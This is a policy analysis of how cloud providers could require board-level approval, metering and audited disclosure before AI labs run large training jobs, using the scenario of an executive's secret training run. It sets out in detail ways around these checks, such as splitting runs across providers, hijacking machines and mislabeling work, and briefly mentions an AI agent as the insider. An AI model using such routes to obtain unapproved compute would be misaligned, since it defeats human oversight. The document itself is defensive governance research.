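Researchers have meanwhile concentrated on ways to check how labs use their machines. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends that the US speed up work on verification technology so that parties who distrust each other can make agreements about AI. Fist also co-wrote the 2024 proposal on cloud providers. The full report from his think tank, the Institute for Progress (IFP), recommends that the US build a fully verifiable data center. The first option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace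 the US frontier* is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, which a government might enforce by making companies use all their computing power to run existing models (inference).

These ideas would help a government or a rival check whether a lab was keeping to an agreement. The provider's records would be useful for these checks as well as for approvals, so their contents matter.

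### What a provider can observe

Heim and colleagues used interviews with providers, the providers' privacy policies and other public information to work out what providers can see and how easily a customer could disguise it.

| Information | Examples | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Company name, payment details, network addresses | Yes, much of it |
| Billing | Type and number of machines, hours of use | Hardly at all |
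| Whole cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | By changing how the work runs, probably at some cost in speed |
| Single machines | How busy the chips and their memory are | By the same means, and only some providers collect it |
| The work itself | Code, training data, model settings | Providers normally can't look at it |

The provider's most reliable numbers are in its billing records, since it has to get them right to be paid. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommends a threshold in total operations for this reason. Providers already bill by the chip-hour (one chip rented for one hour) and can convert chip-hours into operations.

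The result depends on utilization, which a provider can either assume or estimate from measurements of the machines. A run of 80 million chip-hours on H100s comes to 10²⁶ FLOP at 35% utilization and 1.3 × 10²⁶ at 45%. Either figure is an upper limit for any one model, because the provider doesn't know which operations went into that model.

Power and network data can show roughly what kind of work the machines are doing. Heim and colleagues expected a large training run to keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with heavy traffic between machines and little to the internet. A service that answers users' questions would have more internet traffic. In one experiment they cite, a program identified the type of model in AI jobs with 95% accuracy, using a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs. They doubt that this would carry over to a commercial cloud, partly because researchers mostly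 ran the test jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware.

Even 95% accuracy might not be good enough. Suppose a provider's program examines 1,000 large jobs, ten of which are undeclared training runs, and classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It will catch nine or ten of the undeclared runs and wrongly flag about 50 ordinary jobs. About five out of six flags will be false, and each false flag will mean an awkward call to a customer.

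*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect training from power use alone. During training, the chips usually finish each step at about the same time before starting the next, so a data center's power use rises and falls with the steps. In simulations, the detection method found at least 96% of runs by operators who claimed to be serving users and made no effort to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Of eight ways to hide a run, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the method for short periods, and even then it caught most runs within a day. The simulations don't show how well it would work in a real data center with many customers. An approval scheme would also need it less, because a provider can read its own meters and already knows which customer has which machines.

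Training has also become harder to recognize since 2024. Labs now improve models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the results. Generating those attempts is inference, so a program that detects only the steady pattern of conventional training could miss much of this work. A provider would do better to count all the chip-hours in an account, whatever they are for.

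A provider can't tell whether the training examples teach the model loyalty to the chief technology officer, or whether the lab has run the safety tests it claims. Providers promise not to look at customers' data without permission, except to keep their systems working or when the law compels them. A lab would be unlikely to give up that promise, which also protects its trade secrets.

### A procedure for one run

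No provider offers the following procedure, which combines existing cloud features with a few that a provider would have to add. The example is a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which needs about 37,200 H100s for ninety days, or 80 million chip-hours. If a machine with eight H100s costs $50 an hour, as in the earlier spend limit example, the run costs about $500 million.

The lab's board signs a contract with the provider well before any run. The contract names one account for large training runs, and the provider keeps that account's accelerator quota at zero and excludes it from automatic increases. The contract also names three approvers: the head of the safety team, the head of security, and a board member who isn't an executive. The research leaders who propose runs are not approvers.

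Banks have long handled company accounts in a similar way. A board gives the bank a list of people who may sign, and often requires two signatures above a certain amount. The provider should check a change to its own list of approvers as carefully as a training run. It could require a signature from the board member, wait two weeks, and tell everyone on the old list. Otherwise the chief technology officer could replace an approver and start his run the next day.

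The lab declares the run by sending the provider a form that lists the number and type of machines (4,650 AWS p5.48xlarge instances), the region, the dates, the expected chip-hours and FLOP, the purpose, and the person in charge. For this run, the purpose might be "pre-training of our next general-purpose model". The provider checks that the numbers are consistent.

The lab and the provider also have to agree on how to convert chips into FLOP. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10²⁶ operations in ninety days take around 60,000 H100s at 34% utilization. That is 60% more chips than in this example, at almost the same utilization. Their estimate implies a peak speed of about 630 teraFLOP/s per chip, while Nvidia lists 989 for the H100s in AWS's machines. If the contract doesn't specify a peak speed, the lab can choose whichever figure keeps a run below a threshold.

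The provider sends all three approvers the declaration as it received it from the lab, so that nobody at the lab can show the approvers one set of numbers and the provider another. It needs consent from two of them, including the board member. The approvers should not reply through the lab's email or login system, which an administrator could control. The provider could instead give each of them a hardware key, a small device that proves its holder is taking part, after checking their identity in person.

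As with the two-person rule, each approver also has to understand the request, so the head of safety should be able to ask the research team questions before signing.

**Deciding.** The provider grants the request if it meets criteria in the contract:

- The declaration is complete and its arithmetic is right.
- The required approvers have signed this version of it.
- The list of approvers hasn't changed in the past two weeks.
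- The lab has no unexplained overrun from an earlier run.
- The lab has shown proof of any notice or approval that the law requires.

The provider replies within three working days. If it refuses, it gives a written reason and tells all three approvers, because they would want to know if someone had tried to start a run without their consent. Leaving 37,200 chips idle for three days would cost nearly $17 million at the same prices, so the lab should file the form while the chips are still busy with other work.

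The provider raises the account's quota from zero to 912,000 vCPUs, enough for 4,750 machines, including 100 spares to replace any that break. AWS's example of a quota request has no end date, so the provider would have to add one, along with a program to enforce it. If the provider or another outside party also controls an SCP that denies accelerators, that party lifts the denial for this account at the same time. The approval lapses if the lab doesn't use it within two weeks.

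**Metering.** The provider adds up the chip-hours every day and compares the total with the declaration. The contract sets a ceiling of 88 million chip-hours, about 10% above the plan.

| What the meter shows | Likely explanation | What the provider does |
|---|---|---|
| About 6.2 million chip-hours a week | The run is on schedule | Nothing |
| 3 million chip-hours in a week | Breakdowns, or the lab has paused the run | Asks the person in charge |
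| B200 machines in place of H100s | The lab has moved to faster chips | Recalculates the FLOP and asks for new signatures |
| The total reaches 88 million chip-hours | Restarts, or extra work | Tells all the approvers and blocks new machines until they sign an extension |

The check on chip types matters because AWS's quota wouldn't prevent a switch to B200s, and 80 million chip-hours on B200s would come to about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than twice what the approvers had authorized.

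The meter should count all the work in the account, including failed attempts. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could hide much of their work from oversight if the rules counted only the final training run and left out recomputation and abandoned versions. If the run goes wrong on day 20 and the engineers go back to a copy of the model saved on day 15, the meter should still count the about 4.5 million chip-hours used in the five lost days.

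On a run this size, a 10% margin is nearly 10²⁵ FLOP, about the European Union's threshold. The contract should therefore cancel any unused margin when the run ends, so that nobody can save it for another model.

To close the run on day 90, the provider cuts the lab's quota back to zero. This doesn't stop machines that are already running, so the provider also has to shut those down, as AWS does at the end of a Capacity Block. It warns the lab and the approvers a week ahead. Training programs regularly save copies of the model, so a lab shut down by mistake should lose hours or days of work rather than the whole run. The provider then sends the approvers a one-page report listing the machines, dates and chip-hours. If the lab wants to train the model further, it files a new declaration that includes the compute already used.

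### Ways around the procedure

If the chief technology officer files a declaration, the provider will send it to the head of safety and the board member, and he will have to deceive or recruit at least one of them. Recruiting the heads of safety and security won't be enough, because the provider won't act without the board member's signature.

He could deceive all three. They would sign for what they believed was a training run for the company's next model, and his engineers would add training examples that make the model favor him. The provider's records would still match the declaration. The procedure does not guard against this, so the lab would need other defenses, such as a second engineer's review of the training data.

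His group could also wait for a legitimate run to start and then take over its machines without asking the provider. Power use might dip briefly between jobs, but breakdowns cause dips too. The researchers would notice if the group took all the machines and stopped their run, but not if it took only a tenth and blamed hardware faults.

Chips that can prove what software they are running would make a takeover harder. Many modern processors, including the H100, can do this with a trusted execution environment, a protected area that keeps the code inside it secret. The approvers could sign a digital fingerprint of the training program along with the declaration. The chips would report the fingerprint of the program they had loaded, and the provider would compare the two fingerprints without seeing the code. Heim and colleagues describe this general approach but note that nobody has fully tested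 it in commercial use, and that researchers have explored it less for training than for checking finished models. Engineers also fix bugs during a long run, and each fix would change the fingerprint and require a new signature.

A lab could also split the run among providers. If it rented 37,200 H100s from three providers in turn, for thirty days each, it would use about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at each one. Providers that looked only at their own totals would not detect a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to watch the rate of use as well, since a customer with 37,200 H100s is on course for 10²⁶ FLOP in ninety days whether or not it stays that long. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible* concludes that split runs in general can likely be detected, given its assumptions about what cloud providers can measure. An approval procedure can also be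 triggered by the number of chips. If the lab had such a contract with all three providers, each would ask for signatures before the first machine started.

The easiest way around the procedure is to train outside the dedicated account. A lab also needs machines for experiments and for serving its users, and it can't get signatures for every small job. A group that can take 12,000 chips from that general supply can train without the provider's consent.

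### Audited compute disclosures

Regularly accounting for all of a lab's machines would also cover the general supply. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company keep a database of everything it runs, so that outsiders could confirm a slowdown in work on more capable AI if companies ever agree to one.

Each job's entry lists the GPU-hours used, the chip type, the time, and who or what started the job. Entries for research jobs also link to the code and datasets and identify any AI agent that launched the job, which would help if the insider were an AI system. The company sorts jobs by whether they make its models more capable and publishes each category's share of its computing power, perhaps every two weeks. In one example, capabilities research uses 64% of the computing power, customers use 19%, and 7% is idle. The disclosure also describes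 a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company says don't improve capabilities. A third-party auditor checks the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown. They worry most about computing power missing from the company's own records and capabilities research labeled as something else. They also list deception by executives and conspiracies unknown to the leadership, which together fit the chief technology officer's scheme fairly well. They argue that further measures could reduce the error to about 6%, even if companies were trying hard to cheat.

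Some of these disclosures could be checked against provider records. Suppose a lab rents 100,000 H100s from one provider, which bills it for 33.6 million chip-hours over two weeks. The group's secret run on 12,000 of those chips uses about 4 million chip-hours.

If the group leaves its run out of the database, the lab's entries will total 29.6 million chip-hours, 12% less than the provider billed, and the auditor can ask about the difference. If the group records the machines as idle, the provider's power readings will show that they were busy. If it records them as serving customers, the provider might notice that they had little internet traffic. The provider wouldn't need to publish any of this or see the lab's database. It could send the auditor its totals for each account and chip type to compare with the lab's entries.

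Provider records are weaker evidence about the purpose of research. If the group describes its run as safety research, the provider sees only a training run, and safety researchers sometimes need those too. The random sample would probably expose the lie, because Dean and Larsen draw projects in proportion to their computing power, and a run on 12,000 chips would use most of the computing power in that category.

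But the group can truthfully enter its run as capabilities research, because the run does make a model more capable. It can also give a real engineer's name and a plausible title. The entry will match the provider's bill, the auditor will find no error, and the board will see a capabilities share that looks normal for a company with no agreement to slow down. The lab could close this gap by adding a column for an approval number and requiring one for any job above, say, 1,000 chips. The auditor would then check the numbers against the approvers' own list.

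An error of 6% could also hide a sizable run. If it means 6% of the lab's total computing power, a lab with 100,000 H100s could lose track of 6,000 of them. Over ninety days at 35% utilization, those chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the European threshold. For the earlier lab with 16,000 H100s, the same error would cover only 960 chips, so a group using 12,000 would stand out.

Disclosure can't replace approval because it comes after a run has started. But a ninety-day run would span about six reporting periods, so the first report could reach the board with most of the training still to come. Dean and Larsen expect that executives who had to publish such figures would check them carefully inside the company to avoid publishing something false. Those checks would help a board that wanted to discover secret runs, even if nobody outside the company challenged the numbers.

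### Checking consent and judging safety

In the procedure above, the provider confirms that the lab followed its own approval process but does not judge whether the run is safe. A provider could confirm this with a list of names, a way to reach those people and someone to read a form. To judge safety, it would need to know what data the lab was using, how capable the model might become, what the lab's tests had found and how the lab would respond to bad results. The provider can observe almost none of this, and the lab would have to reveal some of its most valuable secrets to explain it.

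Some providers also have a conflict of interest because they build competing models. If Google Cloud could refuse a customer's run as unsafe, the customer would reasonably wonder whether Google's own AI business had influenced the decision. The contract's narrow criteria give the provider few pretexts for refusing, and the lab can show an arbitrator that it met the criteria.

A narrow check would not stop a lab from training a dangerous model if its board, safety team and security team all approved the run. Preventing that is a task for regulators or outside evaluators with access to the lab. The provider could add their approval to its list of things to check, as in the licensing schemes that Heim and colleagues describe, where the government judges the developer and the provider only checks that the approval exists.

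Providers should still be able to raise doubts about a run. Their staff see many training runs, and some would find it strange if a customer described 37,200 GPUs for ninety days as an "infrastructure test". The contract could let the provider take such doubts to all three approvers and wait for them to confirm the run, without letting it refuse. A false alarm would delay the lab by a day or two. If the doubts were justified, the board member would get a question about the run from someone who doesn't work for the chief technology officer.

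## How much of a lab's computing power a provider can gate

A provider can ask for signatures only when a lab needs something from it. The procedure above therefore depends on how much of its computing power a lab rents, how many companies it rents from, and how often it has to ask for more.

### Where five labs get their computing power

The most detailed public figures are in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The group estimates how much computing power each of five labs could use at the end of 2025, regardless of who owned the chips. It converts every chip into H100 equivalents by comparing peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic.

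According to Epoch AI, cloud partners own virtually all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the neocloud CoreWeave. Anthropic rented mostly from Amazon and Google in 2025, and added CoreWeave and SpaceX in 2026.

The other three labs belong to companies with their own data centers. Google DeepMind uses Google's chips, Meta Superintelligence Labs mostly uses Meta's, and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, mostly uses SpaceX's. A parent company may use many of its chips for other purposes. Epoch AI thinks DeepMind gets between a third and two thirds of Google's working AI chips. Google rents out many of the others, including some to Anthropic.

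Epoch AI's central estimates for the five labs add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents, and outside providers supplied about half of that. Even if all of those providers had adopted an approval procedure by the end of 2025, the procedures would not have covered the other half.

Plans for later years are much larger. OpenAI has reportedly leased a 10-gigawatt (GW) data center campus, about five times the capacity it used at the end of 2025 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). At the Stargate site in New Mexico, Oracle will own the chips and OpenAI will use them (Epoch AI, *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*). OpenAI has also reportedly signed a six-year deal to rent 457 megawatts of AMD-based capacity from TensorWave, a neocloud (ServerNews, *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct*). Anthropic has deals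 with AWS and two neoclouds, Lambda and Nscale (De Andres, 2026, *Anthropic signs $35B cloud deal with Nvidia-backed provider*), and plans to buy up to 2 GW of GPU capacity from AMD (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD*). The figures for Meta's Hyperion site in Heffernan's *SpaceX* come from an Epoch AI database.

The table lists working capacity in H100 equivalents unless it lists a power figure. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW), and OpenAI got about 900,000 H100 equivalents from each gigawatt.

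| Lab | Where its chips come from | Working at the end of 2025 | Working in 2026 | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | 1.74 million (1.9 GW) | — | 457 MW from TensorWave (2027 to early 2028); 5.1 million at Oracle's New Mexico site (late 2028); 10 GW from SB Energy (lease reported August 2026) |
| Anthropic | Rents from Amazon, Google, SpaceX and CoreWeave | 1.19 million (about 1.4 GW) | About 480,000 more by mid-2026, from SpaceX and an Amazon campus in Indiana | 350 MW from Lambda and 460 MW from Nscale (deals reported 2026); up to 2 GW of AMD chips (from 2027); up to 5 GW from AWS (ten-year deal) |
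| Google DeepMind | Uses Google's chips | 1.58 million | — | About 110,000 GPUs that Google rents from SpaceX (from October 2026), not necessarily for DeepMind |
| Meta | Mostly uses its own chips | 1.0 million | 1.6 GW at the Hyperion site, for the whole company (October) | 5 GW at Hyperion |
| SpaceXAI | Mostly uses SpaceX's chips | 635,000 | About 1.1 million (mid-2026) | 1.8 million at the Colossus 2 site (early 2027), partly for tenants |

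Planned capacity doesn't always arrive. In August 2026 TensorWave agreed to lease up to 650 MW at a Texas campus, but ServerNews reports that the deal ended after the two sides missed the deadline to complete it. Estimates of working capacity are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Anthropic runs from 0.84 to 1.72 million, and the main evidence for the estimate is a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for investors.

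### Machines already running

The chief technology officer in the earlier example needed 12,000 H100s. At a lab as large as Anthropic, that would be about 1% of the chips available at the end of 2025, so his group would have no reason to ask a provider for more.

Anthropic described how it uses its machines in its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed with US regulators in October before a planned share sale. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company runs its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides that resource. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, of which at most 27% went to serving paying customers and at least two thirds went to training, research and internal use. A provider that checked only new rentals would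 not learn when Anthropic moved machines from one of these uses to another.

A lab may not be able to move all the machines that run its models. Cloud companies sell access to those models through their own services, such as Amazon's Bedrock, and Epoch AI notes that the lab may not control the machines these services use. Epoch estimates that such services used roughly 10% of Anthropic's computing power in 2025.

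To gate the rest, a provider could rent machines in blocks that expire, so that the lab would regularly return its capacity and declare what it wanted the next block for. AWS's Capacity Blocks already expire. With 30-day blocks, the lab would make about twelve declarations a year for each machine. The provider would renew the blocks for an approved run without interruption, and shut down the other machines before handing them back.

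The main drawback is lost time. If a lab rents 100,000 H100s and each handover takes 12 hours to save work, test the machines and restart the lab's software, the lab would lose about 146 hours a year, or 1.7% of its computing time. At the earlier price of $50 an hour for eight chips, that is $91 million of an annual bill of about $5.5 billion. Large customers probably pay much less per chip (Epoch AI estimates about $1.95 an hour for Anthropic in 2024, against $6.25 here), but the percentage would be the same at any price. The lab could stagger the expiry dates to keep its products running.

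A group could still train in secret until its block expired. In 30 days, 12,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over the European threshold. The group could also declare that a new block is for customers and then train on it, so the provider would have to compare each declaration with the machines' power use and internet traffic.

### Clusters that serve one lab

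Providers give some labs a dedicated cluster, a large group of machines that only one customer uses. IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026) describes one at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis, that gives Anthropic more than 300 MW and roughly 220,000 Nvidia GPUs for training and serving customers. Amazon built another in Indiana as part of Project Rainier, its program of data centers for Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that this campus had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025 and presumes that Anthropic was its only or main user. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) puts Anthropic's dedicated capacity under long-term commitments in early 2026 at 3.5 GW.

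A provider has little reason to use quotas when one customer rents the whole building, and if it does use them, it will probably set them to the full contracted capacity on the first day. The organization policies described earlier are features of AWS, Google Cloud and Azure, and other providers may have nothing equivalent. Some hand over physical servers, and the lab runs its own scheduler on them.

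The newest providers may also have the least experience reviewing requests. *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a six-year contract with Volta, which had just launched. A company that new has probably had little time to build an approval service, although a lab's board could ask for one in the contract.

Approval is easiest to require before the provider hands over the machines, which often happens in stages. Tom's Hardware reports that Nscale bills Anthropic only as it delivers machines and Anthropic accepts them. TensorWave plans to deliver OpenAI's machines over about a year. A contract could require two signatures and a statement of what the machines are for at each stage. But once the lab accepts the last stage, it no longer needs anything from the provider.

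After that, the provider would need some control over the cluster itself. For example, it could keep control of the fast network between the machines, divide the cluster into blocks of 1,000 chips, and connect the blocks only after the approvers had signed. One block of H100s at 35% utilization would perform about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in ninety days, well below the European threshold. Researchers have found ways to train over slower connections, so dividing the cluster would make a large secret run harder but not impossible.

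The lab would lose flexibility, because its researchers would need signatures for any experiment on more than 1,000 chips and a fault in the provider's network controls could stop a legitimate run. A thief who broke into those controls might also get closer to the lab's models. A lab that rented a whole data center partly to keep other companies out would object to this risk more than to filing a form.

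### Work spread over several providers

Anthropic has built software that decides which work runs on which chips at which provider. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company spent years on what it calls a "proprietary orchestration layer." The software covers Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and AMD GPUs. It lowers costs and makes Anthropic less dependent on any one supplier.

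A secret group could use software like this to free machines at a single provider. If the lab served customers from both AWS and Google Cloud, the group could move all the customer traffic to Google Cloud and train on the AWS machines. AWS would see the same number of machines running and send the same bill. Google would see more customer demand, which is normal for a growing company. Splitting a single training run between the two providers would be harder, because the group would have to adapt its training program to different chips and connect distant data centers.

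The share of a lab's computing power that one provider can watch also changes quickly. At the end of 2025, Amazon's Trainium campuses probably supplied 500,000 to 700,000 of Anthropic's 1.19 million H100 equivalents, or roughly half, according to Epoch AI. The contracts named in the prospectus, which run as late as 2036, total between $782 billion and $807 billion by Tom's Hardware's count, and Amazon's minimum of $110 billion is about 14% of that. The comparison is rough because the total mixes minimums, maximums and estimates, but AWS is becoming a smaller part of Anthropic's supply.

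Providers could close this gap by sharing records. Each would report a lab's chip-hours to the same auditor, who would convert them into one unit and compare the total with the runs the lab's approvers had signed. The conversion is straightforward. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) counts a million of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 million H100 equivalents. The scheme could begin with few members, since Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. It would also need the neoclouds, because a group looking for unmonitored machines would go to whichever provider hadn't joined.

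Labs would worry about who else might see the records. Forlini reports that Anthropic already warns investors that its cloud suppliers, which compete with it, could learn about its computing needs and use this in their own strategy. The auditor would therefore have to keep each provider's figures from the others. Its record of every member lab's growth would also make it an attractive target for spies. If the providers reported monthly, a run could be several weeks old before the auditor saw it. To stop a run before it started, each provider would have to check with the auditor before adding machines.

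### The lab as its own provider

In a company's own data centers, the staff who would have to refuse a run work for the same company as the person who wants it. Google still has some separation, because an executive at DeepMind can't necessarily give orders to the people who allocate Google's machines. Requiring those people's consent could stop a group inside DeepMind. It would be a much weaker check on an executive above both DeepMind and the allocators, the common superior in the earlier two-person rule calculation. Meta has a similar structure. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI lab gets about half of the company's working AI chips, and most of the rest are probably used to choose posts and advertisements for its social networks. A group with a senior enough backer could take some of those as well.

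Anthropic is moving in the same direction with a plan called Anthropic Direct. Partners provide the land, power and buildings and run the data centers, and Anthropic leases the computing power from them. According to Forlini, Anthropic began signing these agreements around the end of September 2026, owes $125.2 billion in rent over five years, and expects the plan to make up a growing share of its investment in computing.

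Such arrangements divide the provider's role among several companies. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, describes a twenty-year lease by TeraWulf of about 401 MW at a Kentucky campus. It also describes a separate company that bought Google's chips with about $35 billion of debt and leases them to Anthropic. A landlord could cut the power to a whole building but could not refuse a single run. The chips' owner may never handle them, and its lenders mainly want the rent. None of these companies necessarily runs software through which the lab must request machines.

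To enforce an approval rule, an outsider would need some control inside the lab's systems. An auditor could hold one of two keys that the scheduler requires for any job above 1,000 chips, or use the chips' ability to prove what software they are running. Auditors' salaries would be trivial next to $125.2 billion in rent, but the lab would be more reluctant to give an outsider access to its most sensitive systems. The auditor would need staff on call at all hours, because a failed key could stop work across the company. It would also have to inspect the machines regularly to check that the lab's administrators had not replaced the scheduler. Unless a law required the arrangement, the lab's leaders could end it.

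### Contracts for machines the lab must pay for

Many of the largest agreements are take-or-pay contracts, in which the customer owes a committed minimum whether or not it uses the machines. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* quotes a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." Similar terms apply at Amazon. In the draft, Anthropic described about 80% of its planned spending as non-cancelable or due regardless of use.

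The final prospectus gives these terms, according to Tom's Hardware:

| Supplier | Amount | Ends | Who can end it early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | July 2033 | Anthropic, if Google commits a material breach and doesn't correct it |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Anthropic, on the same terms |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Anthropic, on the same terms or for machines not delivered |
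| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Either side, with 90 days' notice, after early 2027 |
| Broadcom (chip leases) | About $161.2 billion | Five years from each start | Neither side, except on default |

Most of these terms concern when Anthropic may stop paying. None lets the provider hold back machines until somebody at Anthropic approves a run. A provider that did so would probably be in breach, and Anthropic could leave if the provider didn't release the machines in time. Standard cloud terms usually let a provider suspend an account that hasn't paid or that endangers other customers, but neither condition would cover a secret run by authorized employees on machines the lab has paid for.

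Anthropic warns investors that the computing power it gets from suppliers could be "curtailed, repriced, or terminated". Companies list unlikely events in such warnings, so this is weak evidence that the suppliers have a contractual right to curtail it. The SpaceXAI contract lets the supplier withdraw with 90 days' notice, but the secret run in the example would be over by the time the notice expired.

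Take-or-pay terms can also make a secret run cheaper. Once a lab owes the minimum, using its idle machines adds almost nothing to its costs, and finance staff would see no increase in the bill. The effect is small at a lab that keeps its machines busy. Anthropic says it does, and reports more demand than it can serve. The effect would grow if demand fell. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their use or leave at short notice, while Anthropic can't do the same with most of its suppliers.

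A board that wanted the provider to withhold machines would have to add a contract clause letting the provider keep accelerators out of the training account until the named approvers sign. The clause would specify that this is not a breach and that the minimum payment still applies. The provider would lose no revenue, and its lenders would have little to object to. The lab would pay for machines that sat idle while it waited for signatures.

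A lab and its provider would both have to agree to change an existing contract, and some contracts run for a decade. But labs often sign new ones. According to ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026), which cites The Information, Anthropic agreed to 14.8 GW in 11 months, about ten times what it used at the end of 2025. Its minimum spending commitment at Microsoft also rose from $31.4 billion in the confidential draft to $44.9 billion in the public version. Each of these negotiations would have been a chance to ask for an approval clause.

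### Moving a third of a rented fleet

Suppose a lab rents 100,000 H100s from AWS, in 12,500 machines. It uses half of them to serve customers and half for research and training, roughly the split Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI in 2025. All the machines are in one account, and the lab runs its own scheduler. An administrator then moves 4,167 machines, a third of the total, from serving customers to a new training run.

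| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Machines running | 12,500 | 12,500 |
| Quota used | 2.4 million vCPUs | 2.4 million vCPUs |
| Weekly bill | $105 million | $105 million |
| H100s serving customers | 50,000 | 16,664 |
| H100s on research and training | 50,000 | 83,336 |

AWS receives no request, so it has nothing to approve. At 35% utilization, the 33,336 chips pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about 10 days and 10²⁶ in about 100.

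Customers would notice long before that, because two thirds of the machines that served them would be gone. The reverse happened in 2026, when Anthropic got new capacity from SpaceX and, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic just made a staggering $35 billion bet on Claude*, doubled some usage limits for its coding assistant and removed a restriction at peak hours. The example lab's finance staff would notice too. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned about $6.80 for every dollar it spent on serving customers. If the example lab earned the same, losing $450 million worth of machines for ninety days could cost it about $3 billion in revenue.

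The group could hide the loss by renting replacements. Anthropic buys short-term computing power at a higher price when demand exceeds its capacity, and other labs could do the same. A second provider would receive a truthful request for 33,336 chips to serve customers and would have no reason to ask for signatures. The group could also take its machines from the research half. No customer would complain, but researchers would lose two thirds of their machines.

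Suppose the contract puts the two halves in separate accounts and requires approvers to sign before the training account can be enlarged. To move the machines openly, the lab has to ask AWS to raise that account's quota by about 800,000 vCPUs, and the approvers get a declaration. The group could instead leave the machines in the customer account and train there. To catch this, AWS would have to notice that most of the machines' internet traffic had disappeared while their chips stayed busy, and ask the approvers about it.

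The separation would be expensive for a lab that moves machines every day. If it lends researchers 10,000 of the customer chips for eight hours each night, when fewer people use its products, leaving those chips idle instead would waste $500,000 a night. That is about $183 million a year, or 3.3% of the bill. The contract could allow the loan without signatures. Over ninety days, the researchers would get about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European threshold. If they kept the same chips all day, the total would be 2.7 × 10²⁵, so the allowance would have to limit chip-hours as well as the number of chips.

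## Whether a provider would refuse a large customer

A clause that lets a provider withhold machines has no effect if the provider would never use it. The lab's chief technology officer can't give orders to the provider's staff, but he can complain to the manager who handles the lab's account. The provider may earn billions of dollars a year from the lab, own part of the lab, and sell a rival model.

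### What a refusal could cost

Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI, worth $135 billion, after OpenAI restructured as a for-profit company in 2025, according to AP's *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $81.3B revenue* (2026). The stake had fallen to 24% by September 2026, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). In the quarter that ended that month, Microsoft received $10 billion from its deals with OpenAI, almost 11% of its revenue. Microsoft doesn't disclose how much of this was payment for cloud services and how much was its share of OpenAI's sales, which is 20% according to press reports.

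In January 2026, OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog, the sales it has under contract but has not yet delivered, according to The Decoder's *Nearly half of Microsoft's commercial contract backlog is tied to OpenAI*. That is about $281 billion. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*, its results for the quarter to September, puts the backlog at $677 billion without giving OpenAI's part. If OpenAI's part were still $281 billion, it would now be about 42% of the total, but OpenAI has since used some of it and may have signed more.

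Amazon and Google own smaller shares of Anthropic. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* draws on an amended prospectus from November 2026, which gives Amazon 14.7% and Google 13.7% after Anthropic's share sale. Amazon would own about 23.8% if it converted all its notes into shares. Neither company's shares carry votes, so neither can use them to choose Anthropic's directors. Microsoft has a stake in Anthropic too, having announced a $5 billion investment alongside a $30 billion Azure contract, as Storyboard18's *Microsoft's OpenAI bet drives $7.6 billion profit jump* reports.

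Anthropic's share of the two providers' order books is harder to work out. El Espectador's *Alphabet alerta sobre riesgos de la IA mientras aumentan sus compromisos financieros* gives Google Cloud's backlog as $560.8 billion at the end of September 2026. If that includes all of Anthropic's $114.5 billion minimum commitment to Google, Anthropic accounts for about a fifth of it. At AWS, Anthropic's minimum of $110 billion over ten years averages $11 billion a year, or nearly 9% of AWS's 2025 revenue of roughly $129 billion.

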